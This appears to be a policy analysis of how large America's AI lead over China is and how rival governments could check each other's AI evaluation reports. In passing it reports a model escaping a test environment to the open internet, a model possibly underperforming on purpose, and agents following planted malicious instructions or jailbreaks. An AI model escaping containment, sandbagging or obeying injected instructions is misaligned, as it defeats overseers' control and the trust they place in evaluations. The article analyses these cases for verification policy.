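Most published estimates of the lead are shorter than the year or more that Trump claimed in September, as CBS News reported. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts it at 3 to 12 months. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited experts who put it at 3 to 6 months.

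| Source | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | At least 12 months, perhaps 18 or 24 | He named no measure |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Released models, on a set of tests that CAISI chose in advance |
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI read them | About 2 months | The same model, on tests that DeepSeek chose |
| Lohn | About 6 months | How far Chinese models have tended to trail |
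| Khanna | 3 to 6 months | Expert opinion after Kimi K3 |

These figures don't prove Trump wrong, because they cover only released models and he may have been thinking of unreleased ones, or of chips. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after CAISI made its comparisons, three weeks before Trump spoke. Rankings can change quickly after such a release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third on one index in July to ninth by mid-September. Newer American models had overtaken it, which could happen without any change in its score.

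Claiming a long lead also helped Trump argue against opening American work to China. He could have made the same claim if the lead were four months, so Beijing learns very little from it. DeepSeek had an equally clear interest in appearing close to the frontier.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a way of getting round refusals, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". In December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi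 K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only modestly better than DeepSeek's. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026.

The agency's estimates of a lag come from a statistical method first developed for school exams. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

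CAISI weights five subjects equally. An evaluator that gave mathematics more weight would find a shorter lag from the same results, because the two models are almost level in that subject. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

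The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI likely has its own political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding roughly steady. Both could be accurate because they use different tests.

Khanna objected that CAISI published too little. He cited press reports that officials had blocked some of its assessments and that it had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda. He also complained that one head of the agency had lasted four days and the next about three months. Khanna belongs to the opposition, so he has his own reasons to criticise the agency. But if officials do choose which assessments appear, foreign readers can't treat the published ones as a fair sample.

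The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The Chinese editors who translated *Red Lines* told readers that it did not represent objective fact and called its "security threats" a means of lobbying for the suppression of China. Officials in Beijing would probably dismiss a quick American assessment in the same way, however good the testing was.

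CAISI's work is still more credible than a bare announcement because it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which suggests that it had set the model up properly. It also published findings that did not suit its political superiors. For example, it found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also found that known hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, less than a year after its harsh verdict on DeepSeek's agents.

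Results from private tests are harder to check. Developers can't train on tasks they haven't seen, so PortBench, which is private, is probably a better measure of software skill than a public test. But Beijing can't repeat it, and it is one of the tests on which the Chinese model looks worst.

### The biological weapons declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they added past weapons programmes. Nobody routinely verifies the declarations, and in most years fewer than half the members have sent one.

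The Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For more than a decade Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the declarations they sent from 1987 omitted the programme. Western governments learned how large it was in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia admitted to a past offensive programme, but the American and British governments considered its account incomplete.

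Physical evidence eventually disproved the story about the meat. In the early 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military site that day.

The United States and China have both faced complaints about their declarations of biological weapons and defence work. In 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small plant that could produce microbes and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The US government called the work defensive, but critics objected that it had not declared the work. The State Department accuses China of never declaring an offensive biological programme, while China says it never had one.

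Some of these disputes arose because defensive research can look like weapons work, and AI evaluations can raise the same suspicion. A government that tests whether its model can break into a power grid learns how to both defend and attack grids. The Soviet case also suggests checking a rival's reports against evidence the rival doesn't control. For AI, that evidence could come from engineers who change jobs, logs on a victim's computers or a model that anyone can download.

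### Checks a recipient can make

Retesting is the strongest check when the recipient can get the model. The recipient should first reproduce a score that the developer has published, as CAISI did, so that any later difference is less likely to come from the recipient's own mistakes. It should also run the test enough times to detect a false report. Suppose a government reports that its model completes an intrusion 10% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. If the recipient disputes the report only when its own result would be very unlikely at a 10% rate, ten attempts would expose the understatement about 35% of the time, and thirty attempts about 84%.

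Outside testers can sometimes check a model's behaviour as well. Khanna cited reports that Kimi K3 got out of a third party's test environment in August and reached the open internet. After those reports, a Chinese assurance that the model stays inside its test environment would have been hard to believe.

Beijing can't retest closed American models so easily. Lohn pointed out in April that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what the model could do. Chinese officials therefore have to rely more on published scores, and Washington would have to offer more proof with its reports than it needs from Beijing.

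When retesting is impossible, the recipient can check whether a report fits what it already knows. It could compare a claimed cyber score with the model's public programming scores, or with the developer's previous model and computing power. A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the rival lied. For example, UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, and warned that this estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models. A score on another test could easily conflict with it.

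Repeated reports let the recipient compare what the sender said with what later turned out to be true. If a developer releases a model in January, the recipient can test it and check October's report on whether it had crossed a threshold. Suppose the recipient sees a 50% chance that the sender is always honest and a 50% chance that it hides half of all crossings. Each crossing that the sender admits and later evidence confirms doubles the odds that it is honest, so after four of them the recipient can be 94% confident. But a hundred true reports of "not crossed" would add nothing, because a dishonest sender would have said the same. A government might also tell the truth for years so that it will be believed when it lies about something important.

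The sender also has to lose something if it is caught lying. Suppose a successful lie is worth 20 and the recipient has a 25% chance of catching it. The penalty must be at least 60 to make lying unprofitable. If better checks raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of 20 is enough. The recipient could penalize the sender by no longer sharing its own findings or by making the lie public. Fearon adds that a statement is more credible if leaders would suffer politically at home if it proved false, which is a reason to prefer public statements where secrecy allows. American developers also face legal penalties under California's frontier AI law, which forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers.

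No penalty for false reports can work until the two governments agree on what counts as a true one. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards but said that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*. The rules should also protect honest corrections. A tester may find a misconfigured router, or discover months later that the model was deliberately underperforming. A government that would be punished for admitting such an error has good reason to hide it, so the two sides could agree to penalise only errors that the sender knew about and failed to correct within, say, 30 days.
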